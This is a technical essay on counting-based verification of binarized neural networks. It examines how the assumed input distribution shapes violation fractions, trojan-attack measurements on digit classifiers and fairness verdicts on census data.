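# The choice of input distribution when verifying neural networks by counting

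## What does counting violating inputs measure?

Neural network verification uses logic and systematic search to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some set. Most methods return a yes or a no. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) defines the usual task as deciding whether any change to a given input, within a set limit, makes the network assign a different class. The answer is yes whether one such change exists or a million do.

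A counting method finds or estimates the size of a network's violating set, V, which is the set of inputs on which the network breaks a stated requirement. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) call this task quantitative verification and present a tool for it, NPAQ. They argue that training is a random process, so the existence of some failing input is unsurprising. They also point out that designers of such systems tend to claim that a property holds with high probability, not that it always holds, and a claim like that needs a number to support it.

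The violation fraction is the size of V divided by the number of allowed inputs. In general, it equals the probability of failure only if all allowed inputs are equally likely. That assumption comes in after the network has been translated into a formula and a program has counted the formula's solutions.

### From a network to a formula

Counting requires a finite set of inputs. The methods discussed here mostly apply to binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only the values +1 and −1. Engineers use these networks in small embedded devices because the weights need little memory and bit operations replace most of the arithmetic. The input is also a string of bits. An image of n black-and-white pixels, for example, is one of 2ⁿ possible strings, which together make up the input hypercube, {0,1}ⁿ. Several bits can encode an input value with more than two levels, such as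 a colour value.

A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant, rescales the result (a step known as batch normalization) and outputs only the sign. All of this collapses into a threshold on a sum of bits. Baluta and colleagues work through a neuron with three inputs, all three weights equal to +1, a constant of −2, and a rescaling step that adds 0.37, multiplies by 0.8 and adds 2. The neuron outputs +1 when

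0.8 (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0,

which simplifies to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. Now write each input as xᵢ = 2bᵢ − 1, where the bit bᵢ is 1 for an input of +1 and 0 for an input of −1. The condition becomes b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≥ 1.065. A sum of bits is a whole number, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two of its three input bits are 1. Rounding the threshold up to 2 loses nothing.

A weight of −1 makes the sum count the negated bit, 1 − bᵢ, instead of bᵢ. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) give the general form, in which the neuron's output is true if and only if at least k of its n literals are true, where a literal is a variable or its negation.

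*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to turn a whole deep network into a Boolean formula without approximation. The formula is a conjunction of conditions, one for each neuron, and the output variables of each layer are the input variables of the next. The property under study is added to the conjunction as another formula, such as "the output class differs from the correct one". An assignment of true and false that satisfies the whole conjunction then describes one complete run of the network in which the failure occurs.

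Counting violating inputs can reveal a difference between networks that a yes-or-no check misses. A toy network from Baluta and colleagues has three input bits and five hidden neurons, and it outputs class 1 for the inputs 011, 101 and 111 and class 0 for the other five. Suppose an attacker wants the network to output class 0 for inputs whose third bit is 1 (a trojan attack, with the third bit as its trigger). The original network does this only for 001. Deleting a single connection into one hidden neuron makes it do so for 011 as well. A yes-or-no check gives the same result for both networks, since each has at least one such input, but the count rises from one to two.

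A formula's model count is the number of assignments that satisfy it. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) gives the example "(p or not q) and (q or not p)", which has a model count of 2 because it holds when p and q are both true and when both are false. For a network, the model count of the full formula can differ from the number of violating inputs. Standard solvers accept only a conjunction of clauses, each of which is a list of literals joined by "or". Translating "at least k of n" into clauses adds helper variables, and some of these can take either value, so the same input can be counted more than once.

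In NPAQ's translation of the condition "x₁ and x₃ are both 1", one helper variable remains free, so the clauses have two satisfying assignments even though only one setting of the two inputs meets the condition. Counting only distinct settings of the input bits fixes this. The variables over which a program counts solutions are called the sampling set, and Baluta and colleagues prove that for their encoding, a count over the input bits equals the number of violating inputs. The hidden neurons add no extra solutions because the input determines their values.

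The translation still produces very large formulas. NPAQ's test networks had at most three hidden layers and 51,410 parameters, yet the formulas it could handle had up to about 3.5 million variables. Yang and colleagues avoid this growth by using a solver and a counter that work directly on the neuron conditions. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) instead compiles the network into a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents the Boolean function.

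### Estimating the size of the violating set

Exact model counting is #P-complete, which in practice rules it out for many large formulas, and some of NPAQ's queries range over 2⁹⁶ inputs. Practical tools therefore estimate the count. The dominant method dates from ApproxMC, which *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) presented as the first approximate counter with guarantees to scale on formulas in clause form. The method adds random parity constraints. For each one, the program picks a random subset of the sampling set and tosses a coin to decide whether the number of 1s in that subset must be odd or even. Any given solution meets such a constraint with probability one half, so each new constraint removes roughly half of the solutions. After m constraints, the remaining solutions are those in one cell out of 2ᵐ. Once the cell is small, a satisfiability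 solver (a program that searches for satisfying assignments) lists the solutions in it, and the estimate is their number multiplied by 2ᵐ.

This works even if the cells differ in size. If the formula has S solutions, a cell contains S/2ᵐ of them on average, and the variance is no larger than that average (Lei, Takisaka and colleagues, 2025, *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*). With an average of 50 solutions per cell, the standard deviation is at most about 7, or 14 percent of that average. An unlucky draw of constraints can still give a cell with far too many or too few solutions, so the program repeats the procedure and returns the median, which is wrong only if at least half of the runs err in the same direction.

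The result is an (ε, δ) estimate, which lies between S/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)S with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller ε requires larger cells. Under the formula in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the limit on a cell is about 72 solutions at ε = 0.8 and about 1,300 at ε = 0.1. A smaller δ requires more runs. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) reports that, at ε = 0.8, ApproxMC needed 21 runs for δ = 0.1 and 117 for δ = 0.001. The paper's change to how each run rounds its count reduced these to 5 and 19.

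NPAQ's default settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, give only a loose guarantee. If V fills a quarter of a large hypercube, the reported fraction should fall between 0.14 and 0.45 at least four times out of five. The estimates seem to be much more accurate than that in practice. When Baluta and colleagues varied ε from 0.1 to 0.8 on three formulas, the counts for any one formula differed by at most about 10 percent. The loosest setting took about 16 to 20 minutes per formula, and the tightest took between three and nine hours. But three formulas are a small sample, and the guarantee covers only the wider range.

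Tan and colleagues proved the guarantee in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, and built a checker for individual runs. They also found and fixed minor flaws in the original analysis and a slight bias in the software's random bits. Yang and colleagues extended the checking to binarized networks. Their counter produced fully certified answers for 86 percent of the counting queries in a robustness benchmark, compared with 4 percent for the earlier clause-based approach.

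The probability 1 − δ is over the random choice of parity constraints, and a certified count is a guarantee about the size of V. Neither concerns the inputs that the network will receive.

### Where the distribution enters

Baluta and colleagues divide the count by 2ⁿ to turn it into a probability. They write that giving all inputs the same weight "implicitly assumes a uniform distribution". Under that distribution, each bit is independently 1 with probability one half, so drawing an image amounts to tossing a coin for every pixel. They note that giving inputs different weights could express other distributions, and leave this to future work.

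The same interpretation is common in other papers. For networks with real-valued inputs, where volume replaces the count, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) interprets the "violation rate" as the probability of a violation when inputs are drawn uniformly from the permitted intervals. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) lists, among the things a model count measures, the probability that a random input violates a property. This is correct only if "random" means uniformly random.

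For an arbitrary distribution P over the inputs, the probability of a violation is the sum of P(x) over all x in V. If every P(x) equals 1/2ⁿ, this sum is the size of V divided by 2ⁿ. If the values differ, the size of V no longer determines the sum, and a program has to compute a weighted count, which adds up the weights of the solutions instead of counting them. In the standard form that Zhang and colleagues describe, each variable has its own weight w between 0 and 1, its negation has the weight 1 − w, and the weight of an assignment is the product of the weights of its literals. These literal weights describe a distribution in which the bits are independent.

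This is in some tension with the case for counting. A designer who says that a system works with high probability is presumably talking about the inputs it receives in use. Nobody expects the distribution of those inputs (the deployment distribution) to be uniform, so a uniform count is evidence about the designer's claim only to the extent that the uniform and deployment distributions give V similar probabilities.

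For example, suppose that a network takes two input bits and fails only when both are 1. The hypercube has four points, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and V contains only 11, so the violation fraction is 0.25.

That figure depends on which inputs are allowed, how they are weighted, and which property is under test. If 00 can never occur, three inputs remain and the fraction rises to 1/3. If all four inputs stay but the failure is "at least one bit is 1", V has three members and the fraction is 3/4. Changing only the weights gives other values too.

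The allowed inputs and the property are easy to confuse because both enter the formula as conditions joined by "and". In the trojan example above, the formula requires the third bit to be 1 and the output to be class 0, and one input satisfies it for the original network. Dividing this count by all eight inputs gives 0.125, the probability that a uniformly random input has the trigger and is assigned class 0. Dividing the same count by the four inputs that have the trigger gives 0.25, the probability that a uniformly random input with the trigger is assigned class 0.

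NPAQ's experiments restrict the allowed inputs in several ways, and the percentages it reports are relative to the restricted set:

- Its images have 100 binary pixels, and the trojan queries leave 96 of them free.
- Its largest robustness queries cover about 75 million altered versions of one image, which is the number of ways to flip exactly five pixels out of 100.
- Its census records have 66 bits, three of which encode race. Three bits allow eight codes and the data have five categories, so the formula excludes the three unused codes.

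Excluding an input amounts to giving it a weight of zero and weighting all the others equally. Removing the unused race codes keeps impossible records out of the count, but the five real categories still get equal weight, however common each one is in the data.

Weights can make one allowed input more likely than another. In the two-bit example, with all four inputs allowed and V still equal to {11}, each bit might be 1 with probability 0.1. This does not determine the distribution, because it does not specify how the bits depend on each other. The table shows the uniform distribution and three distributions in which each bit is 1 with probability 0.1.

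| Input | Uniform | Independent bits | Bits always agree | Bits exclude each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 01 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 11 (the violating set) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |

If the bits are independent, the probability of a violation is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the uniform fraction is too high by a factor of 25. Changing ε or δ would not reveal the discrepancy, because 0.25 is the exact uniform answer. If the bits always agree, the probability is 0.1, and if they are never both 1, it is 0, even though the network and V are the same in each case. Literal weights can reproduce only the independent case, because they cannot express dependence between bits. Any other dependence gives a probability between 0 and 0.1, since both bits cannot be 1 more often than either one is, so the uniform fraction is too high however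 the bits are related. With a different V, it could be too low. If the network failed only on 00, the fraction would still be 0.25, but the true probability would be at least 0.8.

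## How does a uniform distribution differ from real inputs?

### What a uniform draw looks like

If a fair coin toss sets each pixel in one of NPAQ's 10×10 images, the number of dark pixels has a mean of 100 × ½ = 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. About 96 percent of all possible images have between 40 and 60 dark pixels. The probability of 20 or fewer dark pixels is about 6 in 10 billion.

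Handwritten digits contain much less ink than uniformly drawn images. NPAQ's images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose pixels average about 13 percent of full intensity. Shrinking an image by averaging barely changes this figure, so a typical 10×10 digit has about as much ink as 13 fully dark pixels. If every pixel of at least half intensity counts as dark, such an image has at most 26 dark pixels. Fewer than one in a million uniform draws have that few. A lower cut-off would count more pixels as dark, but a pen stroke still leaves most of the image blank.

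The difference grows with the size of the image. Under the uniform distribution, the share of dark pixels in an n-pixel image has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 pixels and 1.8 for the 784 pixels of an original MNIST image. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, the probability that at most 20 percent of those 784 pixels are dark is below 10⁻⁶¹.

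Uniform draws also lack strokes. A 10×10 image has 180 pairs of pixels that share a side, and in a uniform draw the two pixels differ in about half of these pairs, or 90. In a plain digit 1, drawn as a vertical bar two pixels wide and eight tall, they differ in only 20. Scattering the same 16 dark pixels at random gives about 49. So even if a count included only images with a realistic amount of ink, most of those images would still be speckle.

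The violation fraction can therefore be almost unrelated to a network's performance on digits. A network could fail on all of the about 7 × 10²⁰ images with 20 or fewer dark pixels and still have a violation fraction of 6 in 10 billion. Another network could fail on every image with 40 to 60 dark pixels, which would give it a violation fraction of 0.96, and never fail on a digit with normal strokes.

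A solver searching for a single failure can also return noise. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) compared the counterexamples that a solver found with and without a constraint tying inputs to the data. The networks were small, took real-valued inputs and classified MNIST images reduced to 14×14 pixels. The property to be verified was that whenever the network predicted a given class, its confidence exceeded a threshold.

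In the unconstrained version, any input could serve as a counterexample. The constrained version added an autoencoder, a second network trained to reproduce its input, which it usually does badly for images unlike its training data. An input counted only if the autoencoder reproduced every pixel to within a set error. Without the constraint, the counterexamples were often random noise, and Xie and colleagues could not identify one that looked close to the original digits. The two counterexamples they show from the constrained version resemble digits.

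This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers judged the images by eye and published a selection. The solver also returns the first violating input it finds, not a uniform sample from the violating set, so the experiment does not measure what share of the violations is noise. It does show that excluding noise need not remove the failures, because for every MNIST network checked, the solver found a violating input that the autoencoder accepted.

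### Uniform over codes, not over people

Weighting all inputs equally produces images that are visibly noise. The effect is harder to spot in a table of personal records, because each value looks normal on its own.

NPAQ's other dataset, Adult, has 48,842 census records with 14 attributes, and the network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Baluta and colleagues give each feature the smallest number of bits that can represent its categories. Race has five categories, so it needs three bits, which give eight codes. With the three unused codes excluded, each category has one code and a fifth of the weight under a uniform distribution. In the records, about 85 percent of people are listed as "White" and less than 1 percent as "Other". Uniform weighting therefore gives "White" less than a quarter of its real share and "Other" about 24 times its real share.

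A category's weight depends only on how many codes stand for it, not on its share of the population. Without the exclusion, three-eighths of the weight would go to records with no valid race. If a designer instead let the three spare codes also stand for "White", that category would have half of the weight and each of the others an eighth.

A common alternative is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own bit and sets exactly one of them to 1. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues use it in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* for a binarized neural network that also predicts income from the Adult data. Five categories take five bits, and only 5 of the 32 strings are valid. If the formula allows only those 5, each category again has a fifth of the weight, so the compact and one-hot codes agree.

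The compact and one-hot codes give very different results if the formula does not exclude bit strings that describe no possible record. Suppose a record has twelve features with five categories each. The share of bit strings that describe a possible record is (5/8)¹², or about 0.4 percent, in the compact code and (5/32)¹², or about 2 in 10 billion, in the one-hot code. Even when the formula excludes the impossible records, the codes differ on what counts as a small change. Changing the category of one feature always flips two bits in the one-hot code but flips one to three in the compact code, so "all inputs within two flips" covers different people.

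Baluta and colleagues divide numerical features such as age into groups, and a uniform count gives every group the same weight however many people are in it. These weights match the data for that feature only if the designer places the boundaries so that each group holds the same number of people, which is generally not the case for groups of equal width.

Matching each feature's distribution to real data would still not give realistic people, because a uniform count also treats the features as independent. One example in the paper by Narodytska and colleagues is a record with the values "Husband", "Male" and "Married", which naturally occur together. Their unrestricted count allows every combination of values, so half of the husbands in it are female.

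That count was part of a test of Anchor, a tool that explains a prediction with a rule such as "White and male". Anchor also estimates the rule's precision, the share of matching inputs that the network puts in the same class. Its estimates averaged over 0.99 on three datasets. The counted precision differed from Anchor's estimate by an average of 0.13 for a set of loan applications, 0.25 for data on reoffending and 0.34 for Adult. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that shared at least half of the remaining features with the original record, the average gaps fell to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

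They conclude that Anchor's figures are too optimistic. That may be right, but Anchor bases its samples on the training data, while the count includes every combination of values, so some of the gap could come from this difference in population rather than from errors in Anchor's estimates. The gap is smaller near real records, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

Results about codes are easily misreported as results about people. Baluta and colleagues find that changing a person's marital status, gender or race, with everything else fixed, changes the prediction for 19 percent of all possible inputs. They then restate this as a result about two individuals who differ in one of those features. But the 19 percent is a share of the allowed codes, and the share among actual people could be higher or lower, depending on whether the affected codes describe common or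 rare combinations.

Images have the same problem, even though they have no explicit list of categories. A uniform count weights a scene by the number of pixel patterns that depict it, not by how often cameras record it.

### Reasons to count uniformly anyway

Uniform weighting needs no model of the data, and such a model is hard to get. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, would ideally verify a property for all "reasonable" inputs, but they point out that this set is difficult to define in most applications, even for handwritten digits. They instead verify the property on small neighbourhoods around test images, assuming that inputs close to valid ones are also reasonable. Narodytska and colleagues likewise need a formula that describes the valid inputs, and note that one might not exist for images. A model learned from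 data, such as the one in the verification tool VeriFlow, can replace a handwritten formula, but its errors affect the result.

A uniform count is also reproducible, because the network, the property and the encoding fully determine the violation fraction. Two teams estimating it independently should agree within their error bounds. If each team instead fit its own model of the data, they might be estimating different quantities.

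This makes the count attractive for comparing networks. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) compares two networks trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 2 in black-and-white images of 16×16 pixels. The networks differed only in their random starting values. The paper defines an image's robustness as the smallest number of pixels that must be flipped to change the network's answer. The team compiled each network into a Boolean circuit that allows efficient counting, and used it to compute the exact average robustness over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

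| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average robustness, all 2²⁵⁶ images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |

The two networks have similar accuracy, but the first is clearly more robust by the uniform average, and it is also more robust on test images. Shi and colleagues prefer it because it should withstand noise and attacks better. However, the gap is smaller on test images, where the first network is only 1.7 times as robust as the second, compared with 3.3 times by the uniform average. The uniform average also overstates the first network's robustness on real digits by a factor of 2.6. A single pair of networks cannot show that the two rankings usually agree.

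Analysts sometimes want to know how a network behaves outside the test set, since an attacker can choose inputs that would never occur naturally. Baluta and colleagues count trojaned inputs over all possible images because the usual evaluation covers only a chosen test set, and the trigger may work quite differently on other images.

Shi and colleagues give another example, using a network that tells 0 from 1 with 98.74 percent test accuracy. In one test image of a 0, they found three white pixels that were enough to determine the network's answer. The network classifies any image in which those three pixels are white as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels contain. Such images make up an eighth of the input hypercube. By filling in the other pixels, the team produced an image that looks like a 1 but that the network classifies as a 0, a flaw that the high test accuracy had not revealed.

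These are good reasons to use a uniform count to describe the function the network computes, but none of them shows that the result is close to the network's failure rate in use.

### Is equal weight a neutral choice?

The principle of indifference would justify reading the count as a probability. Under this principle, someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them equal probabilities. An analyst who knows nothing about future inputs would therefore give each of the 2ⁿ bit strings a probability of 1/2ⁿ.

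The classic objection to treating all possibilities as equally likely when nothing else is known is that the answer depends on how one describes them. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and nothing else is known. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is half a metre or less is 1/2. These cubes have a volume of at most one-eighth of a cubic metre, so the probability is 1/8 if all volumes are equally likely instead, and there is no reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

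Bit encodings have the same problem. Suppose a sensor has four levels, 0 to 3, and a network fails only at level 3. A two-bit binary code has one string for each level, so the violation fraction is 1/4. Another design might use three bits and define the level as the number of 1s. Levels 0 to 3 then have 1, 3, 3 and 1 strings, so the fraction falls to 1/8, even though the sensor, the failure and the analyst's knowledge are the same in both designs.

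A defender of uniform counting can reply that a given network has only one input format, so its hypercube is not arbitrary. This answers the objection for claims about the network's function but not for claims about the world, because the engineer who chose the format was probably thinking about memory or accuracy rather than how often each input occurs. The dependence on input format also limits the argument from comparison, since two networks can be compared only if they share an encoding and a rule for valid inputs. For example, a fraction for a compact encoding of Adult cannot be compared with one for an unconstrained one-hot encoding.

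In most applications, the analyst knows something about real inputs from training data, for example that digits consist of strokes and that husbands are male. The principle of indifference does not justify ignoring this knowledge.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, define a network's global robustness risk as the probability that an input drawn from some distribution has a nearby input on which the network fails. They reject a uniform distribution over the whole input space as "naive", arguing that it does not correspond to meaningful regions and that the resulting counterexamples may not be meaningful either. They want a distribution that concentrates on inputs people recognise, stays away from the true boundaries between classes and is easy to sample from.

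They propose a probabilistic program, which generates an example of a given class by drawing a series of random values, some of which depend on earlier ones. Experts design the program's structure, and its remaining parameters are fitted to training examples.

The criticism of uniform weighting seems right if the goal is to estimate how often a network will fail. But the replacement makes the result depend on the experts' structure, the fitted parameters and the training examples, and the result excludes any failure outside the regions that the program covers. Keeping away from class boundaries also leaves out ambiguous inputs, such as a 4 that could be a 9. These occur in use, and networks are likely to have trouble with them, so the measured risk could be too low.

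Every choice of distribution has drawbacks, so an analyst should at least state which one a result assumes. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for checking that optimizing a network for particular hardware has not changed its behaviour, attaches a named input distribution to every verdict. It estimates probabilities by sampling, so switching to another distribution means replacing only the sampler. A counting tool's distribution depends instead on the encoding, the excluded codes and any weights on the solutions, and readers need to know all three to interpret a reported fraction as a probability.

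## Do results change when the input distribution changes?

Few studies have measured the same network under two input distributions to see whether the results differ. For binarized networks, the most direct evidence comes from NPAQ's experiments with trojan attacks. The clearest cases where changing the distribution reversed the verdict come from fairness research on very small networks with real-valued inputs.

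### Trojan attacks on noise and on digits

Baluta and colleagues planted trojans in digit classifiers with four architectures. For each architecture they made five networks, one for each target digit (0, 1, 4, 5 and 9). They picked internal neurons at random and searched for a trigger pattern that maximized those neurons' outputs. They then retrained the network to output the target digit for images with the trigger and the correct digit for ordinary images. They saved each network after 1, 10 and 30 epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 60 snapshots.

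They measured the attack's success in two ways. The counted share is the percentage of all 2⁹⁶ possible images with the trigger that the network classifies as the target digit. The test share is the same percentage for test images with the trigger added. Both measures use the same network, trigger and definition of success, so they differ only in the remaining 96 pixels, which are set by coin tosses for the counted share and come from handwritten digits for the test share.

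Counting ran out of time on five snapshots. For the other 55, the counted share averages 12.8 percent and the test share 51.3 percent. The gap varies enormously, as these six snapshots show:

| Hidden layers (neurons) | Target digit | Epoch | Counted share | Test share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (100) | 1 | 10 | 70.31% | 74.20% |
| One (100) | 9 | 10 | 12.11% | 61.85% |
| One (100) | 9 | 30 | 0.19% | 77.70% |
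| Two (50, 20) | 5 | 1 | 28.91% | 26.66% |
| Three (200, 100, 100) | 4 | 30 | 0.82% | 82.47% |
| Three (200, 100, 100) | 5 | 30 | 25.39% | 11.96% |

Counting error is too small to explain these differences. With ε = 0.8, the true share should be within a factor of 1.8 of the estimate. If the estimate is 0.19 percent, the true share should be at most 0.34 percent, and if the estimate is 25.39 percent, it should be at least 14.1 percent. In 47 of the 55 snapshots, the test share differs from the estimate by more than this factor.

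The two measures rank the snapshots differently. Their rank correlation across the 55 snapshots is only 0.09, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Baluta and colleagues also checked which of a network's three snapshots each measure rated highest, and the measures agreed for 10 of the 20 networks. Random picks would agree for about seven. One of the ten agreements was automatic because counting finished for only one of that network's snapshots.

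Retraining may have made the two measures diverge. Counting finished at both epoch 10 and epoch 30 for 19 networks. Between those epochs, the test share rose in 14 of these networks, the counted share fell in 14, and both happened in nine. A plausible reason is that retraining used images of digits, so it strengthened the networks' response to the trigger on digits but did not control their response to noise.

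Another problem with using the counted share to measure the attack is that it includes images the network would have assigned to the target digit without the trigger. The published table has no count from before the attack for comparison. Networks may tend to classify noise as certain digits. The counted share averages 19.7 percent for target digit 5 and 3.2 percent for target digit 9, although the average test shares are similar, at 44 and 50 percent.

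This affects the only four cases in which the count is higher than the test result. All four have target digit 5, and three are snapshots of the same three-layer network, with test shares of 8.83, 8.44 and 11.96 percent. About 9 percent of MNIST's test images really are fives, so if the test set included them, the attack on this network may have failed almost completely. The count of 25.39 percent would then mostly show how the network classifies noise.

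The study is still strong evidence that a uniform count can be a poor guide to behaviour on digits. But it compares only two extremes, so it does not show how much it would help to use a partly realistic distribution, such as one with the right amount of ink but no strokes.

### Fairness relative to a population

Many definitions of fairness compare how often a program makes a favourable decision for different groups, which depends on who is in those groups. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) therefore make the input distribution part of the specification in *Fairness as a Program Property*. They call it a population model and write it as a short program that generates random people. It is a precondition, so the verifier has to prove the property assuming that inputs follow this distribution. They note that a program for allocating mortgages might be fair for one pool of applicants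 and unfair for another.

The example is a hiring program that reads two numbers, the rank of an applicant's college (1 is best) and the applicant's years of experience. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. It never reads ethnicity. In the population model, experience has a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 5, and college rank has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10. The model then adds 5 to the college rank of every minority applicant.

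The program hires about 18.6 percent of majority applicants and 9.0 percent of minority applicants, a ratio of 0.48. Without the line of the population model that adds 5, both groups would have the same distribution and the ratio would be exactly 1. A common legal guideline requires a ratio of at least 0.8, so whether the same program passes depends on that line.

The same team built a verifier for such problems. *FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) tests it on 13 classifiers that predict high or low income from the Adult data: five decision trees, five support vector machines (which draw a linear boundary between the classes) and three neural networks. A classifier passes if the rate at which it predicts high income for women is more than 85 percent of the rate for men. Each classifier faces three population models:

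- In the independent model, no variable depends on any other.
- Bayes Net 1 is a Bayesian network, a model in which the distribution of one variable can depend on the values of others.
- Bayes Net 2 adds the constraint that nobody has more years of education than years of age.

FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems within 15 minutes each. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, settled all 39 with VeriFair, a tool that draws random people from the population model until the probability of a wrong verdict is at most 10⁻¹⁰. All 13 classifiers are fair under the independent model, but seven of them (three of the decision trees and four of the support vector machines) are unfair under both Bayes Net 1 and Bayes Net 2.

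None of the decision trees uses a person's sex as an input. In the independent model, sex is unrelated to every other variable, so a classifier that doesn't use it must treat women and men alike, which makes the test trivial. In the Bayesian networks, sex is related to variables that the classifier does use. *FairSquare* also includes two classifiers that its team modified to favour women, and these passed under all three models.

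This comparison nearly isolates the effect of dependence between variables. The classifier and the threshold stay the same, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes the individual variables as similarly distributed in the independent model and Bayes Net 1. The comparison also shows a limitation of literal weights. These weights treat bits as independent, so a weighted count that used them would pass any classifier that ignores sex, whatever the real population looked like.

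But group fairness is unusually sensitive to dependence between input variables, since a classifier that ignores sex can fail the test only through variables related to sex. Other properties may be less sensitive. Switching from Bayes Net 1 to Bayes Net 2 also changed the distribution, but all the verdicts stayed the same.

### Removing impossible people

The population models in this benchmark generate some people who could not exist. Age, years of education and capital gain (yearly profit from selling assets) follow normal distributions without limits, so a person can have a negative age. Bayes Net 2 caps years of education at the person's age, but the age can still be negative, so someone aged −3 has at most −3 years of education.

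Boetius and colleagues verified the benchmark's three neural networks again, using an algorithm that computes guaranteed bounds on probabilities. They first used the original distributions and then versions clipped to realistic ranges. They also checked a second definition of fairness, which compares only qualified women and men. Combining three networks, three population models and two definitions gave 18 problems.

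All 18 verdicts were "fair" under the original distributions. After clipping, 14 were still "fair", three changed to "unfair", and one problem reached the 15-minute limit without a verdict, although the original version had taken 56 seconds. All four exceptions involve NN₃,₂, a network with three inputs and two hidden neurons.

| Population model for NN₃,₂ | Everyone, original | Everyone, clipped | Qualified people, original | Qualified people, clipped |
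|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Bayes Net 1 | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
| Bayes Net 2 | Fair | Unfair | Fair | No verdict |

The network, the threshold and the algorithm were the same in both rounds, so the change in distribution must have caused the reversals. VeriFair, which works quite differently, had also found NN₃,₂ fair under the unclipped models when comparing all women with all men, so the original verdicts were not simply mistakes.

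A reversed verdict does not show how far the underlying ratio moved. For NN₃,₂, a moderate change could have been enough, because the network had probably passed only narrowly under Bayes Net 1. VeriFair samples until there is enough evidence to place the ratio above or below 0.85, and the number of samples it needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the ratio's distance from that threshold. It needed about 21,000 samples for NN₃,₂ under the independent model, where the ratio is exactly 1 because the network does not use sex as an input. Under Bayes Net 1 it needed about 308,000, which suggests a distance about a quarter as large, or a ratio of roughly 0.89. This estimate is crude because it assumes that the network predicts high income about equally often under both models.

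Negative ages may not be the main reason the verdicts changed, though they are an obvious flaw in the original models. *FairSquare* defines qualified people as those aged 18 or over, so the second comparison already excluded people with negative ages. That comparison's verdict still changed under Bayes Net 1.

Capital gain is a more likely cause. NN₃,₂ is the only one of the three networks that takes it as an input. In the Adult records, capital gain averages about $1,100 with a standard deviation of about $7,400, because most people have none and a few have a lot. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would give 44 percent of people a negative capital gain, although the records contain no negative values. If the benchmark's distributions are similar, clipping removed a large part of the population on which the network was originally evaluated.

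The result shows that a proof of fairness can depend on impossible inputs, and that a model fitted to real data can still generate such inputs. It concerns only one tiny network, so it doesn't show how often verdicts would change for larger ones.

Someone therefore has to choose the population model, and the choice can favour one side. Albarghouthi and colleagues suggest that a government agency could publish one, based for example on census data, and that organizations would have to test their programs against it. Bastani and colleagues propose fitting a model to data or, if there is no data, running the test on real people as they arrive. An unfair program tested on real people could be in use for some time before the test detects it. Boetius and colleagues warn against fitting the model to the network's training data. They want experts to build the model carefully, and add that an auditor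 could design one to expose unfairness.

### Percentages over all combinations

NPAQ's fairness study also uses the Adult data, but without a population model. Baluta and colleagues ran it on four binarized networks, one per architecture. The table shows the percentage of allowed feature combinations for which changing one sensitive feature raised or lowered the predicted income.

| Hidden layers | Female to male: raised / lowered | White to Black: raised / lowered | Married to divorced: raised / lowered |
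|---|---|---|---|
| One (100) | 9.13 / 2.07 | 5.57 / 9.16 | 0.00 / 10.78 |
| Two (50, 20) | 18.69 / 6.58 | 14.34 / 8.63 | 4.09 / 20.07 |
| Two (100, 50) | 9.34 / 12.11 | 6.24 / 18.58 | 4.37 / 21.93 |
| Three (200, 100, 100) | 5.84 / 10.19 | 5.84 / 10.35 | 3.81 / 13.75 |

For marital status, the paper's text and table give opposite directions. The figures above come from the table, with its columns read in the way that fits the paper's discussion of gender and race.

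The counts appear to be fairly accurate. NPAQ estimated the raised, lowered and unchanged percentages separately, and their totals, which should be 100, range from 98.4 to 103.1. Any large gap between these percentages and those for real people would therefore probably come from the choice of distribution.

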